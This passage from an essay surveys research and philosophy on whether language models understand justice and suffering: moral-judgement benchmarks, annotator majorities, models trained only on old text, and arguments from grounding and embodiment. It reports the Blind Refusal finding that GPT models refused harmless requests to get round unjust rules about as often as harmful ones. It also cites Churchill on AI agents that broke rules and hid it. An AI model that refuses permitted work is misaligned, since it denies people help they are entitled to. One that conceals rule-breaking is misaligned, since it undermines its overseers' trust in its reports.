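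Cheung and colleagues found both effects in the models. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". The human participants did not, so the models can't simply be repeating how people answer such questions. The tendency is a clear failure because it makes the models' answers depend on a change that should not matter. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier said that people should not rely uncritically on models' advice, even when it looks compelling.

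### Wording, noise and point of view

A changed verdict is not always a response to the change, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. If a model gives its usual verdict with probability *p*, two answers to an identical text will disagree with probability

*2p(1 − p)*

If a model choosing between two verdicts gives the same one 95% of the time, two independent runs on identical wording will differ 9.5% of the time. So if 9.5% of its verdicts change after someone edits the wording, the edit may have had no effect.

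*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of check to 129,156 judgements. The cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each case in several versions. Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, but the models also gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of cases when the text was unedited, so there is little sign that small changes in wording mattered.

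Telling the story from another point of view, with the same facts, changed 24.3% of verdicts. In over a third of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but changed with the point of view. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a careful reader trusts a bystander more than somebody defending himself. The changes were also concentrated in ambiguous cases, where a small consideration can change the verdict. But the researchers worry that people who present their side skilfully would get better verdicts, which would matter if a tenant and a landlord both asked a model who was right. The four models are out of date, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

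### A judge unmoved by sympathy

In law, officials are supposed to ignore some facts that would matter in ordinary life. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the material portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Students in the earlier experiment had decided the same way, but the judges were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

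GPT-4o's rulings don't show whether it detected the defendant's suffering, because a model that detected it and treated it as legally irrelevant would give the same rulings as one that missed it. Missing it seems less likely, since the sympathetic version was meant to be obvious and even much smaller models represent pain that a text states plainly. More likely, GPT-4o was either following the law or imitating legal writing. In published judgments, judges argue from precedent and seldom admit to sympathy, so a model that had learned only how they justify their rulings would also look like a strict formalist.

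Another experiment could help decide between these possibilities by putting the same sympathetic facts into a case where the law allows hardship to count, such as choosing a sentence within a permitted range. If the model gave a lighter sentence there, but the same facts didn't change its decision in the appeal, it would be distinguishing cases where suffering is legally relevant from cases where it isn't. If the facts made no difference in either case, the worry that the model cannot give suffering any weight would be much stronger.

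Posner and Saran say that whether the model was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for. On one view, the human judges let an irrelevant fact sway them. On another, they sensed that the rule would produce an injustice in this case, which is close to what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom. The sample is too small to show much about judges in general, since the 31 people were divided among four versions, with about eight for each.

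### Results from 2026

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) presents MORPH-1K, a test of 1,000 generated cases. The researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then repeated the question with irrelevant material added. The models often listed more or fewer features than before, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

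Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* explains that the additions included irrelevant details and a surrounding chat transcript. A model with only half a billion parameters did badly on the noisy versions, so the test is not so easy that any model would pass. Still, the paper says that such tests are better at detecting failure than at certifying success. A model could give stable lists by picking out phrases that usually signal a moral issue, such as "without her consent", and Sandy's story has very few of those.

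Lazar, a philosopher whose laboratory worked on this test, thinks models' competence on single written cases is now "solved or solvable". Part of his evidence comes from MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for judging answers to moral dilemmas. The best models' answers met about 60% to 70% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Lazar's group found these figures hard to interpret, because there was no human score to compare them with and the philosophers had worked from different instructions than the models. So the group gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria, and the models' agreement with the experts rose as high as 89%. This is good evidence that models can list the considerations that bear on a dilemma. But listing considerations does not require deciding between them, and the philosophers' criteria for 500 cases are public, so future models may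 have been trained on them.

Lazar also acknowledges that whoever reduces a real situation to 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. Almost all the studies in his earlier survey with Snoswell and Kilov had the same limitation.

*Blind Refusal* (2026), another study from his laboratory, varies whether a model has good reason to refuse a request, which clearly should affect its answer. Each request was for help getting round a rule, such as (to invent an example) a landlord's ban on tenants telling each other their rent. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would harm nobody. In control cases the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, and xAI's Grok was about equally willing to help in both. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between the two better, but also refused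 some requests they should have helped with.

Whether a rule was unjust made almost no difference to what the GPT models did. They might still have called the rule unjust if asked. Lazar blames their behavior on how companies train models to respect rules, not on a lack of ability. Snoswell and colleagues had already noted that models understand moral concepts better than they act on them.

Lazar's group also tested whether a model's evaluations were consistent with each other, using "ladders" of seven statements that become steadily better or worse in one respect. A ladder might say that a city houses 10 more families, then 100, then 1,000. The models ranked the statements within each ladder as expected about 97% of the time. The researchers then made the models choose 20 times between each statement and an unrelated one, such as a museum getting a new wing. A model that ranks housing 1,000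 families above housing 100 should choose the 1,000 over the museum wing at least as often as it chooses the 100.

The best models kept to this order in 70% to 80% of cases, and a model without the later stages of training did so in about 10%. (Lazar describes the score as the share of cases with violations, but his comparison makes sense only if it is the share without them.) Chance explains some of the failures. With 20 choices, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two neighbouring statements can easily come out in the wrong order. The models were more coherent on topics close to those in their safety training. Lazar suspects that on less familiar topics a model falls back on the inconsistent attitudes in its original training text, but his group has not tested this yet.

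May told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent, although future ones might be. He and Lazar disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "competence" means. Lazar is mostly describing the ability to recognise and understand reasons in a single case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a much more demanding sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models do not have it. Correct verdicts on new cases, however many, would not settle whether a model was competent in that sense.

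## Whose idea of justice does a model learn, and can it find an injustice nobody has named?

Researchers can only mark a model's verdict correct by comparing it with somebody's judgement. For a plain case of cruelty, it hardly matters whose judgement they use. People disagree more about justice, and what a model learns about it depends on who wrote its training text, who labelled its examples and who rated its answers.

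### From 60–40 to a single answer

Suppose developers ask 100 people whether a landlord may enter a tenant's flat without notice to show it to a buyer, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. A training set usually has one label per case, so the developers record the majority's answer, "acceptable", and the disagreement disappears, as it did in Delphi's short verdicts.

Now suppose the 40 are tenants and the 60 own their homes. What a model could learn from their answers depends on which information the developers keep.

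| What the developers keep | What the model could learn |
|---|---|
| One label | A landlord may enter without notice |
| The overall split | 60% of people accept this and 40% don't |
| The split by group | Every tenant objects and no homeowner does |

The overall split is better than a single label, but it would be the same if tenants and homeowners each divided 60–40. It also depends on whom the developers recruit. With 10 tenants and 90 homeowners, the same opinions would give a 90–10 split, and the case would look settled. Some developers also discard annotators who often disagree with the majority because they assume these annotators are careless, which could remove all the tenants.

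The tenants aren't necessarily right just because the rule about notice affects them. It affects landlords too, and they might all oppose it. But the tenants probably know something that the homeowners don't, such as what it is like to find strangers in the kitchen. A developer who drops the tenants' answers loses that evidence as well as 40 votes.

Later training can make the majority's view even more dominant. Developers usually have people compare pairs of chatbot answers, fit a scoring formula to these comparisons, and then train the model to give answers that score highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer saying that the landlord did nothing wrong to one saying that he should have given notice. The standard formula scores the preferred answer higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

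Training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the model began by giving each answer half the time, the best compromise is to give them in the ratio

*(60/40)^(1/β)*

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 1, the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. If *β* is 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. The outcome depends on what the raters like, however. If they preferred an answer that set out both views, the same training would favour that one.

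### Whose text and whose standard

Most of what a language model contains comes from its original training text, and some communities have far more text online than others. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) reports that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little digital content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large amount. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that English-centred text can skew models towards the values of rich Western societies, and that this skew may persist even in multilingual models.

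Training a model on different text can change what it associates with a word. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares a model trained on nineteenth-century text with a modern one. In the older model, the words closest to "progress" include "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in the modern one they include "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

Models' moral views differ from the public's average view, though. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral cases that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. (Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely,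 so the trend may depend on the test.) The comparison can't show whether the training text or the later ratings caused the difference.

Benchmarks can then make one view the standard. Branford and Kraft point out that benchmark designers call their labels "ground truth", and that developers build systems to score well against those labels. For example, many developers measure offensive language with an automated scorer called Perspective, which has become a standard despite known biases. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several over-represented men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks.

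Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking can contribute to what Young called cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's experience becomes the norm for everyone. They don't blame individual researchers, because each has good reason to use the same benchmark as everyone else. A benchmark of moral verdicts would have the same effect as a questionnaire about Western facts if its labels came from a similarly narrow group.

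The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made a more radical criticism in a 2021 article on algorithmic injustice. She argued that most proposed remedies are technical and do not start from the communities that algorithms harm most. She wanted researchers to think of people as existing through their relations with others, and to treat ethics as a continuing practice instead of a method applied once. On this view, better recruitment would not fix the landlord example, because the developers would still be asking 100 isolated people about one sentence rather than working with tenants to find out which questions to ask.

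The study of knee pain gives some support to Birhane's approach, because patients' own reports revealed what the standard grade had missed. But tenants disagree with one another too. Relational ethics makes it more visible who decides which tenants to consult and what to do when they differ, but somebody still has to make those decisions.

In October 2026, a group of philosophers and linguists raised a similar complaint about language in their Cagliari Statement, which Weinberg (2026) quotes at length in *Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*. They describe "cross-linguistic deference", in which developers may treat differences between a model's answers in different languages as errors and correct them towards the English answer, although only about 6% of the world's people speak English natively. The signatories want developers to train models separately for each language, using data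 on how ordinary speakers use their words.

The statement is most persuasive about differences in meaning. Suppose speakers of another language apply the word that dictionaries translate as "unjust" to fewer cases than English speakers do. Their word may have a narrower meaning, and making the two match would teach the model to misuse it. But if they mean the same thing and disagree with English speakers about which arrangements are unjust, English usage can't establish who is right. Neither can the majority view among those speakers, since a whole community can be wrong about justice. Data on how people use words would help a model speak their language, but it couldn't settle that disagreement.

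### Several views in one model

One reply to all these critics is that a language model can represent more than one view. Its training text contains both tenants' leaflets and landlords' newsletters, and predicting each well requires tracking what each side tends to think. If so, a model could describe the 60–40 split and who is on each side, and leave the verdict to the user.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, so the models had more than one moral outlook to draw on. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 complete sentences about contested subjects with a judgement. In 94 of 300 early attempts, the model commented on the question instead of taking a side. However, a model can adapt to its listener or call a question controversial without being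 able to report who holds which view.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral verdicts changed with the language of the question, but that the changes only partly matched the values of people who speak those languages. Someone who asked in Hindi to get an Indian view could therefore get an answer that few Indians share. This complicates the Cagliari Statement's complaint, because a model that doesn't defer to English may still fail to represent local speakers.

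None of these experiments tests the reply directly. A researcher could ask a model what share of tenants and of homeowners would accept the landlord's visit, then compare its estimates with a survey. Even if the estimates were accurate, an agency that used the model to sort complaints would still need one decision for each complaint. And a model's estimates can only cover views that people have expressed.

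### Before "sexual harassment" had a name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, discusses a case in which people had no words for what they needed to say. Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University, where an eminent professor repeatedly groped her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She developed chronic pains, asked for a transfer, did not get one and resigned. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she could not explain on the form why she had left, so she wrote that it was for personal reasons, and the office refused her claim.

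In 1975 Wood met other women who had had similar experiences. They decided to speak publicly about them, realised that they had no name for what had happened, and after trying several phrases settled on "sexual harassment". Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation a hermeneutical injustice, meaning that she suffered because her society lacked a shared concept for what was happening to her. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did him no harm. Fricker traces the gap to unequal power, since women had little part in the professions that shape public understanding, such as law, journalism and academia.

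A machine learning model trained before 1975 would have had the same gap. If developers had trained it to predict why people leave their jobs, it would have learned the answer "personal reasons" from Wood's form, and an accurate model would have repeated that answer for the next woman. Few women had described such treatment in print, partly because they expected not to be believed. In much of the text that did mention it, the writer would have called it flirting or said that the woman had no sense of humour.

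But the cases had something in common whether or not anyone had named it. Suppose that over eight years nine professors each lose two secretaries and a tenth loses 12, and all the secretaries write that they left for "personal reasons". A simple program could pick out the tenth professor. It could not tell harassment from a bad temper, because both might leave identical records, but it could show an investigator where to ask questions.

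A language model would have had more relevant material to learn from, because literature described the behaviour long before it had a name. In Samuel Richardson's novel *Pamela* (1740), a maidservant resists her employer's advances. In Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906), a boss forces a worker to sleep with him by threatening her family's jobs. Suitable analogies were available too. People already condemned officials who demanded bribes from those who depended on them, and American law had banned sex discrimination by employers since 1964. The women who met in 1975 built their concept from existing words and existing ideas about fairness at work.

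Those materials could also have misled a learner. Pamela marries her employer, and the novel presents the marriage as the reward for her virtue. A model trained on such stories might have connected Wood's experience with courtship. A model could probably have represented what the cases shared, but whether it would have classed them with bribery instead of romance is much less certain.

### Models trained on old text

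Researchers can now test part of this, because several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 does not work as well because, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs*, no prompt can fully remove what it has learned about later events. Their Ranke-4B models have cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931.

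Yakura and colleagues had Talkie and a modern model, GPT-5.5, judge 12 practices, including paid work for married women and women in high office. The two models took opposite sides on ten. Talkie judged interracial marriage "unsuccessful" because racial differences were "hostile to harmony".

The researchers chose contested subjects, so the figure of ten out of 12 exaggerates how far the two models differ about morality in general. They also had to make GPT-5.5 choose a side. It is also unclear how well Talkie represents public opinion in its period. Eight of the 12 items came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority of respondents on five. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls are an imperfect check, because the earliest dates from 1936 and some from decades later.

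Old texts contain conflicting views of justice. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) analyses debates in which some members demanded votes for women and others predicted the ruin of the country. Parliamentary debates make up only 0.36% of TypewriterLM's training text, and court proceedings, where poorer people sometimes speak, make up 0.07%. Almost 98% comes from books in Harvard's library. A Substack essay, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, found that Talkie tends to invent characters such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen. A model trained on text from before a cut-off date therefore learns the outlook of people who published before that date, which may be quite unlike a servant's view of her employer.

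The most interesting result for Wood's case comes from Yakura and colleagues' study, in which participants talked with Talkie. They often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but contradicted this in its judgements about particular groups. Reformers of the period often pointed out the same kind of inconsistency to their opponents. Such a model already contains a principle that counts against its own judgements, but it does not apply the principle unprompted.

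Even that principle may not come from the old text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' page for the model, says they trained the chat version on old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, then improved it using another language model as a judge. Luo and colleagues warn that this kind of training brings in modern assumptions. They also report that Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some later text. The verdicts on the 12 practices are safer evidence, because Yakura and colleagues took them from a version without the chat training.

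### Testing for an unnamed injustice

A better test would give Wood's story, without the word "harassment", to a model with a cut-off of 1946 and no modern tuning. It would prove little if the model only condemned the professor, because many earlier writers would have called his behaviour indecent, or an insult to a woman's honour, without recognising that she was wronged as an employee. Similarly, some people in the parliamentary debates supported women's rights, as most people now do, but on the grounds that women were fragile or morally pure, which many now reject.

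Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes injustice at work from indecency by varying the professor's power over Wood's job. In one version he could have her dismissed, and in another he would be a visitor with no influence in the department. His behavior is equally indecent in both, so a model that detected only indecency should rate them the same. If it rated the first worse and mentioned her job, it would be using the feature that later made harassment a matter of discrimination. Researchers could also mix 20 accounts like Wood's with ordinary resignations and ask the model what some of them have in common, which is roughly what the women worked out for themselves in 1975.

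A different approach is to train models to anticipate changes in values. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) offers 18 models covering nine centuries of text, along with a task of predicting moral progress from the past. One baseline method extrapolates from earlier changes. This might work for a reform already gaining support, but enthusiasm for eugenics was also growing in the early twentieth century, and extrapolation alone would have predicted more of it. Extrapolation also needs an earlier change to start from, and hardly anyone wrote about Wood's problem as a problem before 1975.

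In historical cases, researchers know which answer to look for. But if a model identified an injustice that nobody has named yet, its answer would be scored as wrong against today's labels. In the same way, a benchmark from 1970 would have penalized any model that gave a reason other than "personal" for Wood's resignation. To find out whether the model was right, someone would have to ask the people concerned whether its answer describes what is happening to them.

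## Does understanding justice or suffering require a body, feelings or a stake in the outcome?

A language model that passed every test described so far would judge unfamiliar cases as well as a good judge, change its verdict only when a relevant fact changed, and occasionally point out an injustice that had no name. Experiments can establish that a model sorts cases correctly, and that it represents the relevant information internally and uses it. Some philosophers could accept all that but would still deny that the model understood justice. They would say that it didn't mean by "unjust" what people mean, or that it didn't understand why injustice matters.

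### An octopus that learns English

The best-known argument about meaning comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a link between form and something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of things people try to communicate with them, meaning is a relation

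*M ⊆ E × I*

*M* is a list of pairs, each matching an expression with something a speaker could use it to communicate. One pair matches "Open the window!" with a speaker's wish to have a real window opened. Understanding an expression means working out from the words what the speaker wanted to communicate.

1. To learn what words mean, a system must learn which expressions go with which communicative purposes.
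2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Nobody could work out the purposes from the expressions alone.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn what words mean.

Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to argue that expressions alone are not enough. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", but it could not build one because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give her a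 useful answer.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot would do better. That doesn't prove that it knows what a bear is, because its training text includes hiking guides, while the octopus had overheard only small talk. But Bender and Koller also predicted that however much the octopus overheard, its use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone who knew what the words referred to. On everyday subjects, this divergence is now hard to find in chatbots.

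Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning if its training data also included, for example, photographs or labels marking that one sentence follows from another. Most chatbots have had further training on people's ratings, and many also process images. Researchers disagree even about models trained only on text. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers thought such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

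### What "justice" refers to

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that the octopus story assumes that words get their meaning from what they refer to. One of their counterexamples is "justice", which everyone finds meaningful although there is nothing to point at. Even "postage stamp" is hard to explain by reference, because we can imagine stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house or only online. What makes something a stamp is its connection with payment, letters and delivery. On their view, a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role among other concepts. A model could learn these roles from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as physicists could learn about gravity from the movements of the moon.

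If that is right, a model has part of the concept of justice when its internal states connect "unjust" with rights, promises and punishment in roughly the way people do. Researchers can measure such connections crudely by the angles between moral directions. The finding that fairness lies closer to authority than to care would then be a small piece of evidence about what "fair" means in these models.

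This reply works better for justice than for suffering. Part of what people mean by "toothache" is a feeling, which no number of connections to concepts like "dentist" and "painkiller" seems to supply. Piantadosi and Hill can allow for this because they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They expect a system without reference to have a poorer concept rather than none.

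Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent, so relations between concepts cannot determine which network describes our world. For example, someone who had only our books, and nothing to compare them with, could learn that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand, but not which side we call left. "Unjust" may be easier to pin down, but only once some other words refer to real things. If "hungry", "promise" and "prison" do, their connections with "unjust" settle much of what it applies to.

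### Uranium and injustice

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the words of some language models refer to things in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the problem they address as the modern form of an older one about how symbols get their meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the older problem with a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. A learner who knew no Chinese could look up each word but would find only more Chinese words.

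According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, philosophers broadly agree that an internal state is about something when it carries information about that thing through some chain of causes, and learning or selection has given it the function of tracking that thing. Without that function, the state could not be right or wrong about the thing.

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word through a long causal chain of speakers that goes back to people who had handled the material. A model trained on human writing would be one more link in this chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises a similar argument made in 2024 by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. They argue that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has used his name for generations,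 and that models may inherit this ability from the same community.

It is harder to establish that a language model has the job of describing the world correctly, because predicting the next token is a task about text. A model that predicts a common falsehood has done that task well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model acquires the job in later training, when people reward true answers and penalise false ones, because its success then depends on facts outside the text. They add that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for this.

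The account is plausible for uranium but harder to apply to "unjust". People who use the word "uranium" without knowing much about it can defer to chemists, but nobody has the same authority about justice. Someone rating a model's answers can also look up a melting point, but has to use her own judgement to decide whether an eviction is unjust. Training might therefore give the model the function of tracking injustice, or only of tracking what its raters call unjust.

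A child learning the word "unfair" is in much the same position as a model trained on people's judgements. Her parents correct her use of the word by their own judgement, yet she comes to mean unfair by it, not "what my parents call unfair". We can tell partly because she later uses the word to criticise them. If a model could do this too, it would be odd to accept that the child means unfair but deny that the model does.

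*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that they make no claim about whether models understand anything. Their argument supports the claim that a model can mean the same thing by a word as people do, but it leaves open whether the model understands why that thing matters.

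### People who have never felt pain

The next argument applies mainly to suffering.

1. Nobody has the concept of suffering without knowing what suffering is like.
2. Nobody knows what it is like without having suffered.
3. Language models have not suffered.
4. Therefore language models lack the concept of suffering.

More data would not obviously help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything its host perceives and does for a lifetime, and a model trained to continue such recordings from millions of people. They use the example to show that a model can have the richest possible sensory data without direct contact with the world. The example is also relevant to experience, because such a model could predict when someone who touched a stove would cry out, but nothing in the description implies that the model would be in pain.

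The few people born unable to feel physical pain offer a partial test of the argument. *Walking a fine line* summarises studies in which Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of such people as they watched others in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded, as they did in people who can feel pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* adds that people with this condition feel distress at images of bodily damage, so they do more than label the images correctly.

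*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* gives two reasons for caution: the insula and the cingulate cortex may respond to anything striking, not to pain in particular, and the patients also used areas at the front of the brain, so they may have worked out what others felt by taking their perspective. In the study itself, hypnosis that dulled participants' own pain also reduced their brains' response to pain in others, which suggests that personal pain does play some part in how most people understand the pain of others.

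Perspective-taking, or working out what someone feels without feeling it, matters here because it is the most a language model is likely to do. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes a similar conclusion about people born without a limb, who seem to understand pain in that limb by inference.

But people who cannot feel a burn have still been frightened and lonely, and can reason from those experiences. In Danziger's studies, the patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy had stronger responses in certain brain areas, so their understanding may depend on feelings they do have. These patients are good evidence that people can have a concept of pain without having felt it physically. They can't show us whether a system with no feelings at all could have a concept of suffering, and it is hard to think of a human being whose case could show that.

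A thought experiment by Frank Jackson helps to separate referring to something from knowing what it is like. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. She can say truly that ripe tomatoes are red, and by "red" she means the same colour as everyone else. If she learns something when she first sees a ripe tomato, it is what red looks like. Similarly, a model without experience might refer to suffering without knowing what it is like to suffer.

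If a model doesn't know what suffering feels like, that is a stronger objection to the claim that it understands why suffering matters than to the claim that it means what people mean by the word, because much of what is bad about suffering is how it feels. This is less of a problem for understanding justice. A judge who has always owned her home can see why it is unfair to evict a tenant without warning. But if evictions matter partly because of what people go through, a model that doesn't know what that is like would also miss part of why the injustice matters.

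### The amoralist

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that computers lack something more general than feelings. He distinguishes reckoning, the skilful calculation that computers are good at, from judgement, which involves a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Suppose a housing file says that Sandy has moved out, and a clerk meets her on the stairs. A clerk with judgement believes the stairs. A program that only reckons goes on processing the file. Put more formally:

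1. To judge how things are, a system must hold its own records answerable to the world.
2. It can do this only if it cares whether it has got the world right.
3. Present computers do not care about anything.
4. Therefore they reckon but do not judge.

One reply appeals to the amoralist, moral philosophers' term for someone who recognizes that an act is wrong but does not care. An amoralist landlord could agree that cheating his tenants is wrong, explain why, and cheat them without discomfort. If such a person is possible, knowing what is wrong does not require being moved by it, and a machine's indifference would not prove that it was ignorant.

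Some philosophers think there could not be an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong". Many critics suspect that language models use moral words this way. But someone who used "wrong" only in this sense could never say that everybody was mistaken in accepting a practice, because a practice nobody condemned would not count as wrong. An amoralist could recognize that a practice everyone accepts is unjust and still not care. So if a model condemned something that nearly all its training text approved of, and gave good reasons, it would be hard to argue that it was only reporting what others call wrong.

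The amoralist does not refute Smith, however. He is indifferent to his tenants, but he cares whether the rent has arrived, checks his bank statement and is annoyed when he misreads it. He therefore has the kind of stake in being right about the world that Smith requires, although he has no moral concern.

A better reply is that some systems already correct their records against the world, although nothing matters to them. An autopilot, for example, can compare several instruments and ignore the one that disagrees with the others. Smith could answer that the engineers did the caring when they decided in advance which instruments to trust. The disagreement then depends on whether a machine could keep correcting itself in situations its designers had not foreseen. If it could, judgement would not seem to require caring. If machines kept failing in such situations, Smith would have identified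 a practical limitation as well as a philosophical one.

The bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026), in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, makes a related distinction between respecting ethical boundaries and merely staying within them. He mentions AI agents that broke rules and then hid what they had done, and infers that any moral awareness they had depended on reward and punishment. Concealment is some evidence that an agent used information about what was forbidden, but it requires only the expectation of a penalty, which the amoralist also has.

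Churchill also argues that a machine with excellent logic might fail to notice a moral problem, because people notice such problems through emotion, imagination, memory and habit. This claim is partly empirical, and models' success at listing the morally relevant features of written cases is evidence against it. But that success doesn't show whether a model would notice a moral problem while doing another task.

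### A body and a community

Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Klagenfurt, makes the case for embodiment in a 2026 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The Austrian magazine Wiener's *Gewissen lässt sich nicht installieren* ("Conscience cannot be installed") reports his argument, which comes to this:

1. Ethics arises from human existence, which includes a body, vulnerability, emotions, life with other people and the development of character.
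2. AI systems have no body and no place in a community.
3. Therefore they cannot be ethical in the strong sense of being genuine moral agents.

Zwitter accepts that AI systems can be ethical in a weak sense, because developers can train them to produce acceptable results. The magazine compares this to a child who says sorry because his mother is standing next to him. He feels regret later, after he has grazed a knee and a friend no longer wants to play with him.

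The conditions that gave rise to an ability are not always necessary for having it. People presumably began to count because they had animals and debts to keep track of, but a calculator does arithmetic without either. Zwitter therefore needs a further reason to think that ethics, unlike arithmetic, requires the kind of life that produced it. The example of the child suggests one, because he already uses the word correctly but lacks the experience of things going badly for him and for people he likes.

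A body alone would probably not make a machine vulnerable in Zwitter's sense. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Zwitter that embodiment matters but is hopeful about where it leads. He argues that a generally intelligent AI would need a body, and that having one would lead it to share the foundations of human morality, namely coordination, sociality and the recognition of shared resources. Warehouse robots already have bodies, coordinate their movements and share charging points. They can also break, which is bad for the warehouse's owner, but there is little reason to think it is bad for the robot. Vulnerability in Zwitter's sense seems to require that things can go well or badly *for* the machine, so Zwitter's argument depends more on feelings or a stake than on a body.

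Zwitter's conclusion is stronger than a denial of any of the five claims, because it concerns moral agency. A system could mean what people mean by "unjust", and even grasp why injustice matters, without being a moral agent. Zwitter also has a practical motive. When people say that an AI system "wants" or "decides" something, they can lose sight of the responsibility of those who built and deployed it.

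### Asking whether a goal is worth having

The philosopher Sasha Mudd objects to machine reasoning on different grounds, in an essay for the magazine Aeon that Science and Culture Today quotes. She heard a computer scientist tell an audience that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is what intelligence is. Mudd, who sides with Immanuel Kant, saw this as a revival of David Hume's view that reason only serves the passions, by finding ways to get what we already want.

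1. Reason includes the power to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and whether pursuing it treats people as mere tools.
2. A system that only optimises takes its goal as given.
3. Therefore such a system does not reason in the full sense.

On this view, a letting agency's rent-maximising program might find clever ways of replacing poor tenants, but it could never judge whether its aim was decent. Mudd adds that a rational being can imagine a world that has never existed, such as one where somebody has put right an injustice, and act to bring it about.

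Optimisation may describe how a system was made without describing everything it does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet people can ask whether to have children and decide against it. Similarly, training can optimise a model's predictions or ratings and still produce a model that questions the goals people give it. Some models already do this to a small extent. For example, Claude and Gemini considered whether a rule was unjust before refusing to help somebody get round it.

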